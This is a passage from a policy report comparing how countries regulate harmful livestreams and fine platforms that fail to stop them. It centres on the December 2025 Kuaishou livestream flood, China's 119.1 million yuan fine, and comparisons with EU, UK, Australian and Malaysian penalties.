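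Australia's 2019 law applies only to footage made by the perpetrator or an accomplice. It therefore did not cover the stabbing of a bishop at the altar of a Sydney church in April 2024, however violent the footage, because the church's camera recorded the attack while streaming the service. eSafety instead used its general power to demand removal of the worst material, normally within 24 hours. X hid the posts from users in Australia, and the Federal Court refused to extend an order to hide them worldwide. A duty to remove specific items therefore has geographical limits, even though a livestream can be watched across borders.

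Australia also has industry codes, which companies draft and eSafety registers. The first set has applied to social media since December 2023. It requires services to act against child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, and riskier services have heavier obligations. A second set, which took effect in stages from December 2025, covers children's access to pornography, self-harm content and other age-restricted material. Large social media platforms must also keep under-16s from holding accounts.

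Malaysia's Online Safety Act came into force on 1 January 2026. On the same day, social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country automatically became subject to licensing. Licensed services must reduce users' exposure to harmful content, provide tools for reporting and managing it, protect children and prepare an online safety plan. Child sexual abuse material and financial fraud are priority categories, and services must have a way to make them inaccessible.

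Singapore's Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which Parliament passed in November 2025, provides for a commission to help victims of online harm. The commission can direct a platform, an administrator or the person responsible to stop the harm. The first phase, which the government planned to open in the first half of 2026, covers harassment, doxxing, stalking, intimate image abuse and child abuse images. The Act suits someone whose stalker keeps broadcasting about them, but it offers less to viewers of a violent stream, who may not be victims as the Act defines them. A separate code, in force since 2023, requires the most widely used social media services to have systems for limiting harmful content.

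### The United States

American law leaves most decisions about livestreams to the platforms. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of content that somebody else provides, and it protects good-faith decisions to take content down. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to tell a platform what to carry or suppress.

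In July 2024 the Supreme Court gave platforms further support in Moody v. NetChoice, a dispute over Florida and Texas laws that restricted content moderation. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles and orders other people's posts under its own standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that only follows users' behaviour, as much engagement ranking does.

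A federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied that reasoning to TikTok the following month. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The judges held that if a recommended feed is the platform's own expression, Section 230 does not protect the recommendation, because the law covers only other people's content. They suggested that they might have ruled differently if she had found the video by searching. The ruling let her mother's lawsuit continue but did not decide whether TikTok was liable.

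Other courts have disagreed. In February 2025 a federal appeals court in Richmond rejected a suit against Meta by the daughter of a victim of the 2015 Charleston church shooting, who argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The court treated arranging and recommending content as part of a publisher's ordinary work, which Section 230 protects.

Survivors of the livestreamed Buffalo shooting and relatives of victims sued companies including Twitch, Meta and YouTube's owner, arguing that addictive recommendation systems had fed the gunman racist material and that the platforms were defective products. A trial judge let the claims proceed in March 2024, but a New York appeals court ordered their dismissal in July 2025 by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that if the recommendations were other people's content, Section 230 barred the suits, and if they were the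 platforms' own speech, the First Amendment did. The dissenting judges thought the claims concerned product design, not the publication of speech.

The courts disagree about whether a platform automatically wins once its recommendations count as its own speech. The First Amendment does not protect all speech from lawsuits, so the Philadelphia judges could remove one defence without automatically granting the other. The New York majority treated the two defences as together blocking every claim. Until the Supreme Court resolves this, platforms face more legal risk in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, where the Philadelphia court's rulings bind federal judges, than in most of the country. Keeping unchecked livestreams out of recommended feeds would reduce that risk, since hosting a stream remains well protected.

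Congress has imposed a few narrow duties on platforms for specific kinds of content. Platforms must report known child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, but they need not search for it. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required them to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Britain has introduced the same time limit for reported images, and Ofcom plans to consult on the code for it. In both countries, 48 hours is too long to affect a live broadcast, so in practice the limit applies to recordings.

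### Privacy and free expression

British platforms have no legal protection as strong as the First Amendment, so objections to Ofcom's measures have come through consultations and campaigns. Open Rights Group's *The Online Safety Act is Coming for Livestreaming*, written while the 2025 proposals were open for comment, argues against them on civil liberties grounds.

Open Rights Group objects to the proposed age checks on privacy grounds. Livestreamers who did not prove they were adults would lose comments, reactions and gifts, which would push almost all of them to hand over a document or a face scan. People without a passport or driving licence, many of them poor, would find this hardest. The group also objects to scanning private messages. The Act bars Ofcom's codes from recommending such scanning, but Ofcom has a separate power to order the use of accredited technology against child abuse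 material, including in private messages. It cannot use that power until ministers approve accuracy standards and somebody accredits the tools.

The group argues that platforms will remove lawful speech to avoid penalties, as the threshold calculation above would predict. It gives the example of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, when livestreams of clashes with the police contradicted official accounts. Software that detects violence would flag such footage, and a rule withholding it from recommendations until review would keep most viewers from seeing it while it mattered. An appeal would come too late to help. The group also expects automated moderation to treat speakers of Arabic, Pashto and Persian worse than others. There is some evidence for this, as TikTok's sound model transcribed Arabic far less accurately than English.

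A separate complaint is that a ban on all audience interaction with children's streams would apply to a teenager's cello performance as well as to a stream that attracts predators, and would treat a 17-year-old like a small child. Open Rights Group thinks some teenagers would move to places with fewer protections.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), which tracks media law for the Council of Europe, Ofcom accepted that its crisis measure could increase moderation errors when platforms have to balance speed against accuracy, but concluded that the measure was still proportionate to the danger and compatible with privacy law. Under its codes for intimate images, services should manage false positives and have people review an appropriate share of what the software detects. Restricting the recommendation measure to children's feeds would also meet much of the Hong Kong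 objection, whatever Ofcom's reasons for the limit, because adults could still be shown the footage.

The Act has special protections for journalism and content of democratic importance, but they bind only the largest services. LexBlog's *UK online safety update* (2026) reports that Ofcom published its register of those services in July 2026, and that its final guidance on the protections may not come until mid-2027. The crisis measure has applied since November 2026. For some months at least, platforms will have rules on acting quickly during unrest before they have detailed guidance on protecting the journalists who film it.

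### Who must do what, and how fast

The table lists platforms' main duties for harmful livestreams. Words in quotation marks come from the law, which does not define them as a fixed number of minutes.

| Place | Who | What to do about a particular stream or recording | What to have in place beforehand | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Services with user content and links to the UK | Take down illegal content; report child sexual abuse content | Risk assessments, code measures or equivalents, and crisis protocols for services in scope | "Swiftly"; 48 hours for reported intimate images |
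| China | Livestreaming platforms | Stop transmission, delete, keep records and report | Real-name checks, reviewers and the ability to cut a stream off | Immediately |
| EU | All hosting services, with extra duties above 45 million users | Remove known illegal content; warn police of threats to life | Largest platforms: yearly risk assessment, mitigation and audit | "Expeditiously"; one hour after a terrorist-content order |
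| Australia | Content and hosting services | Remove abhorrent violent material; tell police if the violence is in Australia | Measures in the industry codes | "Expeditiously"; normally 24 hours after an eSafety notice |
| Malaysia | Licensed services, including those with eight million users | Make priority harmful content inaccessible | Safety plan, reporting tools and child protection | As the regulator instructs |
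| Singapore | Platforms, administrators and people responsible for the harm | Obey the commission's directions | Code measures, for designated services | By the date in the direction |
| US | Platforms with user content | Remove reported intimate images; report known child sexual abuse material | A removal process for intimate images; no general duty | 48 hours for intimate images |

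## The Kuaishou livestream failure of December 2025

Kuaishou is China's second-largest short-video service, after Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It had about 416 million daily users in the autumn of 2025, and livestreaming brought in 27% of its revenue. On the night of Monday 22 December, it lost control of its livestreams for 90 minutes to two hours.

### The night of 22 December

At around 10 p.m., people scrolling through Kuaishou began to see pornographic and violent livestreams. *AI-powered cyberattack on Kuaishou exposes need to bolster defenses* (Li, 2025) gives the most detailed account, which relies on the Chinese security firm QAX, also known as Qi-Anxin. According to QAX, the attackers used about 17,000 automated accounts and kept up the attack for 90 minutes. Most of the streams seem to have been recordings played as if they were live.

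The figure of 17,000 is an outside firm's estimate of the number of accounts. Counts of the streams are vaguer. Li writes of tens of thousands, while Liu mentions thousands of videos in the CNN report *China's TikTok rival flooded with porn and violent video in cyberattack*.

Ng (2025), in *'Has Kuaishou gone mad?'*, cites Chinese media reports that Kuaishou quickly banned some of the accounts, but new ones took their place. One user complained that reporting the streams was useless. Some streams reportedly drew tens of thousands of viewers, and people shared screen recordings on the messaging app WeChat. Kuaishou's "youth mode", which locks children out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., should have protected those who had it switched on, but Ng describes it as easy to get round.

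Around midnight Kuaishou shut down all livestreaming, including by legitimate hosts. A 90-minute attack starting at 10 p.m. would have ended at 11:30, half an hour before the shutdown. The shutdown may have taken time to complete, or the flood may have eased before it.

Livestreams began to return at about 2 a.m., according to Lv (2025) in *Kuaishou’s Shares Slide After Hackers Flood Livestreams With Explicit Content*. Kuaishou blamed criminals from "underground and gray industries" and said it had told the police and that its other services were unaffected, according to Bamboo Works' *Kuaishou temporarily halts livestreaming service after attack*. On 23 December the app reached second place among free apps in Apple's Chinese store, up from 46th the day before, probably because many people wanted to see what had happened.

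### What failed

The first failure was in the account checks. Chinese rules require streamers to register with an identity document, yet thousands of accounts went live within 90 minutes. Li describes most of them as newly registered, though experts also raised the possibility of stolen accounts or help from an insider. If the accounts were new, the identity check didn't work. Stolen accounts would already have passed the check under their owners' names, and limits on new accounts would have done less to stop them. Public reports do not establish which explanation is correct.

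The second was review capacity. If the 17,000 accounts started streaming at an even pace, about 190 appeared every minute. If a reviewer took 30 seconds to judge and close each stream, 95 reviewers could have kept up. But Wang Liejun of QAX estimated that the attackers posted dozens of items a second. At 24 a second, the platform would have needed 720 reviewers. More than 6,000 people took part in Kuaishou's content-review training in 2025, but that does not show how many were working when the attack came, late on a Monday. Huorong, another Chinese security firm, thought the attack came when defences were at their weakest, according to a headline on DoNews' *快手*, a page that collects news about Kuaishou.

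Banning accounts could not stop the attack because each ban removed only one account and the attackers had thousands. The feed made it worse by showing the streams to strangers. Accounts with no followers can reach tens of thousands of viewers only if the platform recommends them.

The third failure was how long Kuaishou took to halt livestreams. If the 17,000 accounts started broadcasting at an even pace, blocking new broadcasts after 15 minutes would have let in about 2,800 of them, or 83% fewer. Caixin's *Kuaishou Halts Livestreams After Moderation Failure Floods Platform With Explicit Content* (2025) cites Peng Gen, the head of a Beijing security company, who thought the attackers' technology was unsophisticated and blamed management shortcomings and a slow emergency response.

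There is little evidence that the attack was "AI-powered", as much of the coverage called it. According to all the reports, the attackers automated the registration and control of accounts. An outside expert suggested that some streams showed AI-generated faces, but this was a guess about what was likely.

The prospect of losing revenue may help explain the delay. Kuaishou's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* gives livestreaming revenue of 9.66 billion yuan for the last quarter, an average of about 4.4 million yuan an hour, and the late-evening figure is probably higher. Shutting down 90 minutes sooner would have cost roughly 7 million yuan in revenue, some of which belongs to the hosts, and the fine was 17 times that amount.

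### Why the video model did not help

Kuaishou already had KuaiMod for moderating recorded videos, and Caixin reports that Kuaishou's wider moderation system combined automated and human review with large language models. QAX's claim that platforms still rely on manual defences is therefore too simple in Kuaishou's case.

KuaiMod was built for finished uploads, and in doubtful cases it uses viewers' comments, which a stream that has just started doesn't have. Running it continuously would also take a lot of computing power. If it checked every stream in 20-second clips, and each clip took as long to process as an uploaded video, the cluster of 48 graphics cards that handles Kuaishou's daily uploads could follow about 136 streams. Following 17,000 streams would take about 6,000 cards, not counting those needed for legitimate broadcasts. TikTok's small livestream classifier, which is less capable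 but built for the purpose, could follow 17,000 streams with ten cards.

Better detection might not have changed much. Explicit pornography is among the easiest things for a classifier to recognise, and the early bans suggest that Kuaishou was recognising at least some of it. It seems to have lacked a way to turn many detections into one decision about the attack as a whole. This is an inference from the order of events, since no technical account of the failure is public.

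### The decision of 6 February 2026

The Beijing office of the Cyberspace Administration of China investigated under the direction of the national regulator and announced its decision on 6 February 2026. Cao (2026), in *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities*, reports three failings:

- Kuaishou had not met its cybersecurity obligations.
- It had not dealt promptly with system vulnerabilities and other security risks.
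- It had not immediately stopped the transmission of illegal content from users or removed it.

The regulator called the case severe and its effects significantly harmful. It fined Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan (about $17 million) and issued a warning. According to MLex's *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity, content lapses* (2026), the regulator also ordered the company to correct the problems by a deadline, deal strictly with the people responsible and manage accounts as the law and its user agreements require.

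The regulator's announcement, as reported, does not identify the vulnerabilities, how many people saw the streams, or how soon Kuaishou should have acted. It also includes no finding that user data leaked, although QAX had said that the attack compromised such data. Kuaishou's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the company had no significant privacy or data breach that year. Kuaishou has a motive to play down a leak, but the regulator had none, so the lack of such a finding in the announcement favours Kuaishou's account.

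### A sum the law does not explain

MLex and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued CNY 119.1 million fine against Kuaishou Technology* (2026) both identify the Cybersecurity Law as the basis for the decision, and MLex adds the Administrative Penalty Law. Neither gives article numbers or explains how the regulator calculated the amount.

The articles that match the three failings set far lower limits on fines. The Beijing police (北京市公安局) quote Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law in draft penalty guidelines. Under that article, a company that neglected its security duties, including dealing with vulnerabilities, faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refused to correct the problem or if harm followed. Article 68 set fines of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan for serious cases of failing to stop prohibited content. The 2026 amendments, which took effect ten days after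 the attack, raised both limits.

| Failing | Highest fine at the time of the attack | Highest fine since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting security duties | 100,000 yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Not dealing with vulnerabilities | 100,000 yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Not stopping illegal content | 500,000 yuan | 10 million yuan |

The old limits should apply, because the Administrative Penalty Law requires authorities to apply the law in force at the time of the offence unless a later one is more lenient. Even if the regulator fined all three failings separately at the maximum, the total would be 700,000 yuan. The actual fine was 170 times that. Under the new limits, the total would be 30 million yuan, about a quarter of the fine.

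One possible explanation is that the regulator treated the night as many separate violations and added up the fines. For example, 1,191 violations at 100,000 yuan each come to exactly 119.1 million yuan, but this isn't evidence, because any multiple of 100,000 would divide evenly. The regulator may also have relied on another law that the reports don't mention. Chinese law requires the written decision given to the company to state its legal basis, so Kuaishou presumably knows the explanation.

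Outsiders may never learn how the fine was calculated, because Kuaishou accepted it and a court is unlikely to review the calculation unless the company challenges it. Other platforms therefore can't use the case to predict the fine for a similar failure, or to tell which of the three failings added most to the total.

### How Kuaishou and its investors responded

Kuaishou apologised on the day of the decision. Cao reports that it acknowledged shortcomings in its risk awareness, security infrastructure, emergency alerts and internal management. According to Reuters, it also admitted that it had responded too slowly to the attack. Its December statement, by contrast, had focused on the criminals.

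The decision was the third penalty for Kuaishou and its subsidiaries in six months, as Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026) notes. Regulators had punished Kuaishou in September 2025 over its list of trending searches, and on 30 January 2026 an e-commerce subsidiary was fined 26.7 million yuan for, among other things, charging merchants unreasonable fees. The December failure more closely resembles an earlier case from November 2024, when regulators warned Kuaishou for spreading content that bordered on pornography and for not enforcing youth mode properly.

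| Date | Event | Fall in the share price |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | First trading day after the attack | 3.5% to HK$64.35, after falling as much as 6% |
| 6 February 2026 | Fine announced | 2.4% to HK$71.30 |
| 26 March 2026 | Plans for higher AI spending | As much as 14% during the day |

Kuaishou has about 4.35 billion shares, so the December fall took roughly HK$10 billion off its market value, about 75 times the fine. The shares recovered, and by the day of the fine they were 11% above their price after the attack, even after that day's fall. Investors cared more about the cost of AI. KrASIA's *Kuaishou shares fall as AI spending overshadows solid earnings* attributes the March drop to plans to spend about 26 billion yuan on capital investment in 2026. Kuaishou bought back HK$812 million of its own shares in December, more than in any other month of 2025. This may have supported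 the price if some purchases followed the attack.

Kuaishou's business shows little lasting damage. Livestreaming revenue was slightly higher in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to about 8.7 billion yuan, based on the revenue shares in *Kuaishou Technology Announces Second Quarter and Interim 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026), but those figures do not show why. Daily users were up 0.8% on a year earlier, so the platform had not lost users overall.

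#### What the company changed

Kuaishou's 2026 filings are a poor guide to the fine. The company told shareholders in its annual report that no rule breach in 2025 had led to a penalty with a material effect on the group. That is defensible as accounting, because the fine was 0.08% of the year's revenue and 0.6% of its profit. The report's note on events after year-end lists a bond issue in January but not the fine.

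The same report describes a four-stage procedure for security incidents, yearly drills against simulated attackers, and a commitment to repair critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours and high-risk ones within 48. It presents these as standing practice, so they can't be counted as changes made after the attack. They also address a different problem, since a 24-hour deadline suits software flaws but is too long for a flood that lasted 90 minutes.

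A separate campaign in the summer of 2026 against "group livestreams", in which teams of performers compete for paid gifts, offers evidence of change at Kuaishou. 光明网's *中央网信办深入推进网络娱乐团播乱象整治工作* (2026) reports that the national regulator credited the platform with more detailed review standards and more accurate detection of vulgar games and interactions. Kuaishou said it had acted against more than 2,900 livestream rooms and 695 accounts since July, according to 杨's *快手通报：处置直播间2900余个、团播账号695个* (2026). Its penalties ranged from reduced reach and the loss of gift income to a permanent ban on broadcasting.

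These measures target established performers who want to keep their accounts and incomes. They would hardly deter an attacker using disposable accounts. Kuaishou may well have strengthened its defences against mass registration without publicising details that could help the next attacker.

### Victim and violator

Kuaishou was the victim of a crime. The attackers planned and timed the flood of offensive livestreams, and nobody had claimed responsibility when CNN reported on it. Some of the streams would probably have got through on any large platform. A company that does everything reasonable can still fail to stop such streams in the first few minutes, and fining it for those minutes would punish it for something it could not reasonably have prevented.

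The regulator argues that Kuaishou had a legal duty to defend its service, whoever attacked it. The two positions are compatible. Li Huaisheng, a specialist in internet law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Li that a platform that neglects mandatory security duties could be both a victim and an offender.

The regulator has the better argument about Kuaishou's response, and Kuaishou conceded most of it in its apology. The strongest point in Kuaishou's favour is that a complete shutdown is drastic. It cuts off every innocent host, and at 10:10 p.m. managers could not have known whether the attack would be brief or prolonged. But they could have blocked streams from accounts that had never broadcast before, or kept unknown accounts out of recommended feeds, with very little effect on legitimate users. The attack explains why the first streams appeared, but not why the feed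 was still sending people to them an hour later.

The size of the penalty is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell how much of it was for the delay. If a platform expects the same fine whether it stops an attack in 15 minutes or two hours, the fine gives it no reason to hurry. A published scale of fines, with credit for quick action and prompt reporting, would do more to speed up future responses than a large unexplained fine.

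### What to do in a similar attack

The events of 22 December suggest this order, which builds on the staged shutdown described earlier.

1. Raise the alarm on the pattern. A jump in first-time broadcasters, or in bans per minute, shows up before user reports do. On a normal night the platform can measure both and set the trigger well above them.

2. Stop accounts that have never broadcast from going live. The duty manager should be able to do this alone, within minutes, because a false alarm only delays some newcomers.

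3. Take live video out of recommended feeds, except for hosts with a long clean record. This also covers stolen accounts, which step 2 misses.

4. Block the footage as well as the accounts. The attackers replayed recordings, so a matching process like TikTok's could catch a confirmed clip whichever account showed it.

5. If violations still start faster than the platform can close them, block all new broadcasts, and then shut down livestreaming, by a deadline set in advance.

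6. Tell the police and the regulator, save the evidence, and explain the interruption to hosts and viewers. Staff should search the platform's recorded videos for copies too, since viewers were saving the streams.

7. Reopen in stages, starting with established hosts. New accounts should wait until the platform knows how the attackers passed its identity checks, or the same accounts may simply come back.

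## Estimating the penalty for a detection failure

The Kuaishou decision is a poor guide to the next fine, so other platforms have to estimate their risk another way. They can compare the legal maximum with the fines regulators have imposed, but the two usually differ widely.

### What the law allows

The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, according to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, a compliance company's copy of part of the Digital Services Act. It can do so only if the platform broke the Act intentionally or negligently. National regulators, which supervise most smaller platforms, have the same 6% limit.

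*Online Safety Act 2023, Paragraph 4* (2023) sets Britain's maximum fine at the greater of £18 million and 10% of "qualifying worldwide revenue". The law firm Wiggin (2025) explains that this means worldwide revenue from only the regulated parts of a service, such as those where people may encounter user content. If a company earns £10 billion and £4 billion of it comes from cloud computing, its maximum is £600 million, not £1 billion. The £18 million maximum applies when qualifying revenue is below £180 million, so a site earning £5 million a year could in theory be fined more than three years' revenue.

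Australia's law on abhorrent violent material also uses a percentage, while Malaysia and China set fixed sums. The table applies each limit to a firm with revenue of 10 billion in the local currency, so only the last column is comparable across rows.

| Place and breach | Maximum fine | For revenue of 10 billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, any breach of the Digital Services Act by a very large platform | 6% of worldwide turnover | €600 million | 6% |
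| UK, Online Safety Act | Greater of £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | Up to £1 billion | Up to 10% |
| Australia, leaving up abhorrent violent material | Greater of 50,000 penalty units or 10% of annual turnover | A$1 billion | 10% |
| Australia, ignoring an order to follow an industry code | 150,000 penalty units | A$49.5 million | 0.5% |
| Malaysia, Online Safety Act | RM10 million | RM10 million | 0.1% |
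| China, not stopping illegal content | 10 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 0.1% |

The fourth row uses the penalty unit of A$330 that Australia set in November 2024.

The EU can also charge a platform for each day it fails to obey a decision. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, puts the limit at 5% of worldwide annual turnover per day, which would be €500 million a day for this firm. The Commission describes it as 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day. The Commission's version is much more plausible, since Peers's limit would take a year's revenue in 20 days.

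China's maximum fine of 10 million yuan is recent, and is twenty times the old limit according to DLA Piper's *China amendments to cybersecurity law effective 1 January 2026* (2025). The law, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets three bands of fines for a platform that fails to stop illegal content. The ordinary fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. It rises to between 500,000 and 2 million if the platform refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, and to between 2 million and 10 million if the consequences are exceptionally severe. In the top band, the regulator also orders a suspension, a closure or the loss of a licence.

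Kuaishou's fine was almost twelve times the 10 million yuan maximum of the highest band, yet reports of the decision mention no suspension. MLex's *China's record fine against Kuaishou raises questions over discretionary power* (2026) reports that the fine has prompted questions about how the regulator used its discretion. A platform in China could therefore lose more than 10 million yuan.

### Fines for content that got through

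Kuaishou (2026) reported revenue of 142.8 billion yuan for 2025, so the fine was 0.083% of its annual revenue, or a little over seven hours of revenue. If the attack involved 17,000 accounts, as the security firm QAX estimated, the fine was about 7,000 yuan per account.

Another Chinese streaming company, Huya, received a far smaller fine in December 2026. Guangzhou's culture bureau fined the games-streaming specialist 20,000 yuan for carrying an online performance that harmed public morality, and confiscated 587.5 yuan of income from it, according to 快科技's *虎牙因网络表演危害社会公德被罚2万元 违法所得587.5元被没收* (2026). DoNews' *虎牙因传播危害公德内容被罚2万元* (2026), an automatically generated bulletin, dates the decision to 2 December. According to the bulletin, the streamer, the performance and the date of the offence are not public.

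Huya had revenue of 6.5 billion yuan in 2025, according to 环球网's *虎牙发布2025年Q4及全年财报* (2026). At that rate, it takes in revenue equal to the total penalty in about 100 seconds. If Huya had been fined the same share of its revenue as Kuaishou, the fine would have been 5.4 million yuan.

The fines differ partly because the two failures were very different in scale, and partly because the agencies applied different laws. The culture bureau applied rules on internet culture and online performances, which set an ordinary range of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan. The internet regulator used the Cybersecurity Law against Kuaishou. An obscene stream in China can fall under either set of laws, and a platform does not choose which agency opens the case.

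#### Malaysia

Malaysia's communications regulator has opened its first visible enforcement action under the new Online Safety Act against TikTok. The Next Web's *Malaysia issues a statutory demand to TikTok over content moderation failures* describes a formal demand for a moderation plan with firm staffing numbers. The main complaint concerns livestreams and short videos in Tamil. In three meetings, TikTok did not tell the regulator how many moderators review Tamil and Malay content.

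Between January and August 2025, before the Act was in force, the regulator asked TikTok to remove 86,732 videos, and 10,730 of them stayed up. If the regulator imposed the maximum penalty of RM10 million for a failure of that size, TikTok would pay about RM930 for each video that stayed up. But the demand does not specify the events that triggered it or contain a proposed amount.

The regulator is seeking much more from Google. In November 2026 it filed two lawsuits over YouTube, each for RM300 million, or about $146 million in total, according to InternetUA's *Google загрожує штраф майже на $150 млн через нелегальні казино* (2026). The first concerns gambling and fraud. The regulator says it sent YouTube 74,703 notices between 1 January and 28 October, nearly all about illegal gambling. It says YouTube left 4,950 gambling complaints unanswered and took more than 30 days to deal with another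 1,468. The second lawsuit concerns a blogger whose videos kept reappearing despite a court ban. YouTube replied that it follows local law and tries to balance safety with free expression.

Each claim is for 30 times the maximum fine under the Online Safety Act. The limit on fines does not appear to apply because the regulator is seeking compensation, which it links to the public money it spent handling more than 50,000 harmful items. The full $146 million would be about 0.04% of annual revenue for a company the size of Google's parent, Alphabet, which takes in around $400 billion a year. No court has ruled on the claims. The claims concern posted videos, but a regulator could count the hours it spent on a flood of livestreams in the same way.

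### Fines for missing safeguards and paperwork

British and EU regulators have mostly punished platforms for what they failed to set up or disclose. The fines did not require proof that a particular harmful video reached viewers.

| Company | What the regulator punished | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| AVS Group (UK) | No effective age checks on its adult sites; failure to answer an information request | £1 million and £50,000 |
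| Kick Online Entertainment (UK) | The same two failings | £800,000 and £30,000 |
| 8579 LLC (UK) | The same two failings | £1.35 million and £50,000 |
| 4chan (UK) | No effective age checks; no adequate risk assessment; incomplete terms of service | £450,000, £50,000 and £20,000 |
| X (EU) | Misleading "verified" check marks, a poor advertising archive and too little data for researchers | €120 million |

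Kick Online Entertainment runs the adult site motherless.com and is unrelated to the livestreaming site Kick. Ofcom's *Investigation into Kick Online Entertainment S.A’s compliance* (2025) records that the company had no effective age checks from 25 July to 29 December 2025. The £800,000 fine comes to about £5,100 for each of those days.

The Commission's December 2025 fine on X was its first under the Digital Services Act and is by far the largest in the table. The same 6% limit applies to a misleading check mark and to a feed full of violent streams. X published no accounts at the time, so the fine's share of its revenue is uncertain.

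Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have fined a platform yet for failing to detect an offensive livestream. None of the cases in the table involved a livestream. Ofcom's specific proposals for livestreams have not taken effect, and the Commission has issued few fines of any kind. European platforms therefore have no direct precedent for an incident like Kuaishou's, and can judge the likely penalty only from the maximum fine and fines for other failings.

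### Penalties other than fines

A regulator can also supervise a platform more closely. Singapore's media regulator sent letters of caution to X and TikTok and placed both under enhanced supervision after their systems failed to find and remove child sexual exploitation and terrorism content, according to the OECD's machine-written summary *Singapore Regulator Warns X and TikTok Over AI Failures*. The platforms must improve or face further action. Singapore's maximum fine for breaching its social media code is S$1 million, so supervision may well cost a large platform more than the fine.

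In August 2025 Raphaël Graven, a streamer known as Jean Pormanove, died during a broadcast on the livestreaming site Kick that had run for more than ten days. Viewers had watched other participants hit and humiliate him, though an autopsy found that blows had not caused his death. The French government then announced that it would sue Kick for negligence. French law lets a judge order any measure likely to prevent or stop harm from online content, such as closing a channel or blocking a site. A court order suits a case like this one, where the abuse had been public for a long time and closing the channel would have prevented more harm than a later fine.

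#### Suspensions and blocks

Chinese law lets regulators suspend a platform's business even in serious cases that fall below the top penalty band. Kuaishou earned 39.1 billion yuan from livestreaming in 2025, about 107 million a day, so a 27-hour livestreaming suspension would have cost it about as much in lost revenue as the fine.

In the most serious cases, British courts can order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it. Bristows' *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act* calls these orders business disruption measures. They matter most against companies that fines cannot easily reach. 4chan sued Ofcom in an American court in August 2025 instead of complying with its demands.

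Peers notes that EU law sets a very high threshold for banning a platform. A temporary block requires, among other things, a continuing breach that causes serious harm and amounts to a crime threatening people's lives or safety. A livestreamed killing could meet part of that test, but failing to detect a single stream would rarely show a continuing breach.

#### Sanctions on streamers

Chinese regulators also have platforms punish the people on screen. By 24 August 2026, a campaign against group livestreams had penalized more than 7,200 rooms, over 2,200 of them severely, according to China Daily's *Over 7,200 livestream rooms punished by national cyberspace body* (2026). Platforms also removed several of the agencies that manage performers. Global Times' *China’s cyberspace regulator penalizes over 1,840 accounts for misconduct in group livestreaming* (2026) reports that penalties for individual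 accounts ranged from comment restrictions and reduced reach to permanent bans on streaming. In one case a platform closed an account because children had taken part.

An agency that risks losing all its performers has a reason to supervise each of them, which no classifier can do.

### What raises or lowers the amount

#### Speed and duration

Under the Digital Services Act, fines depend on the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of a breach. Duration also influenced Ofcom's decisions. *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement with new fines over age-assurance failures* (Antoniou, 2026) attributes the difference between the Kick Online and 8579 fines to scale and outcome. Kick Online had one main site and had fixed it, while 8579 had several, and one still had no proper age checks when Ofcom decided the case.

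British regulators count these breaches in months, whereas a livestream failure lasts minutes. No regulator has published a rate per minute of delay. A European regulator might count a longer period than the incident itself. For example, if the platform had gone two years without an emergency plan, the breach would have lasted two years.

#### Repetition

Kuaishou already had a poor record before the fine, though for different kinds of offences. In September 2025, regulators summoned representatives of Kuaishou and the social media company Weibo over trending searches, issued warnings and ordered corrections, The Standard reported. A different agency fined Kuaishou's e-commerce subsidiary in January 2026 for, among other things, inflated sales data and illegal trade in wildlife, according to Caixin's *China Fines Kuaishou Unit $3.8 Million for E-Commerce Violations* (2026). The February decision,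 as reported, does not mention either case, so it is unclear whether the earlier penalties increased the later one.

Huya's record suggests that a repeat offence does not necessarily bring a larger fine. In 2022 a district culture bureau fined the company 20,000 yuan and confiscated 913.5 yuan after four streamers made vulgar movements in dance performances. By then Huya had corrected the problems and punished the streamers. Four years later, it was fined the same amount for a second offence.

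#### Cooperation

The effect of cooperation on penalties is clearest in Britain. Ofcom sent Kick Online a provisional decision on 19 November 2025, and the company added an age check that could meet the standard by 29 December, but it still paid £800,000. Novi Ltd, another operator, added age checks, and Ofcom closed the case without making any findings, according to Reed Smith. The cases may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that fixing a problem promptly reduces the penalty far more than fixing it late.

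In the EU a platform can offer binding commitments to change its practices, which Peers compares to a settlement. If the Commission accepts them before its final decision, it does not fine the platform. TikTok did this in 2024, when it agreed to withdraw a rewards programme from the EU about three and a half months after the Commission opened its case. A platform that breaks such a commitment can be fined the full 6%.

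Chinese law also allows lighter penalties for cooperation. Mondaq's *China tightens cybersecurity law* lists the grounds, which include voluntarily limiting the harm, helping investigators and reporting misconduct that regulators did not know about. Kuaishou told the police and stopped its own livestreams, which should have counted in its favour. It is impossible to tell whether it did, because the starting figure for the fine is not public.

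#### Records and answers

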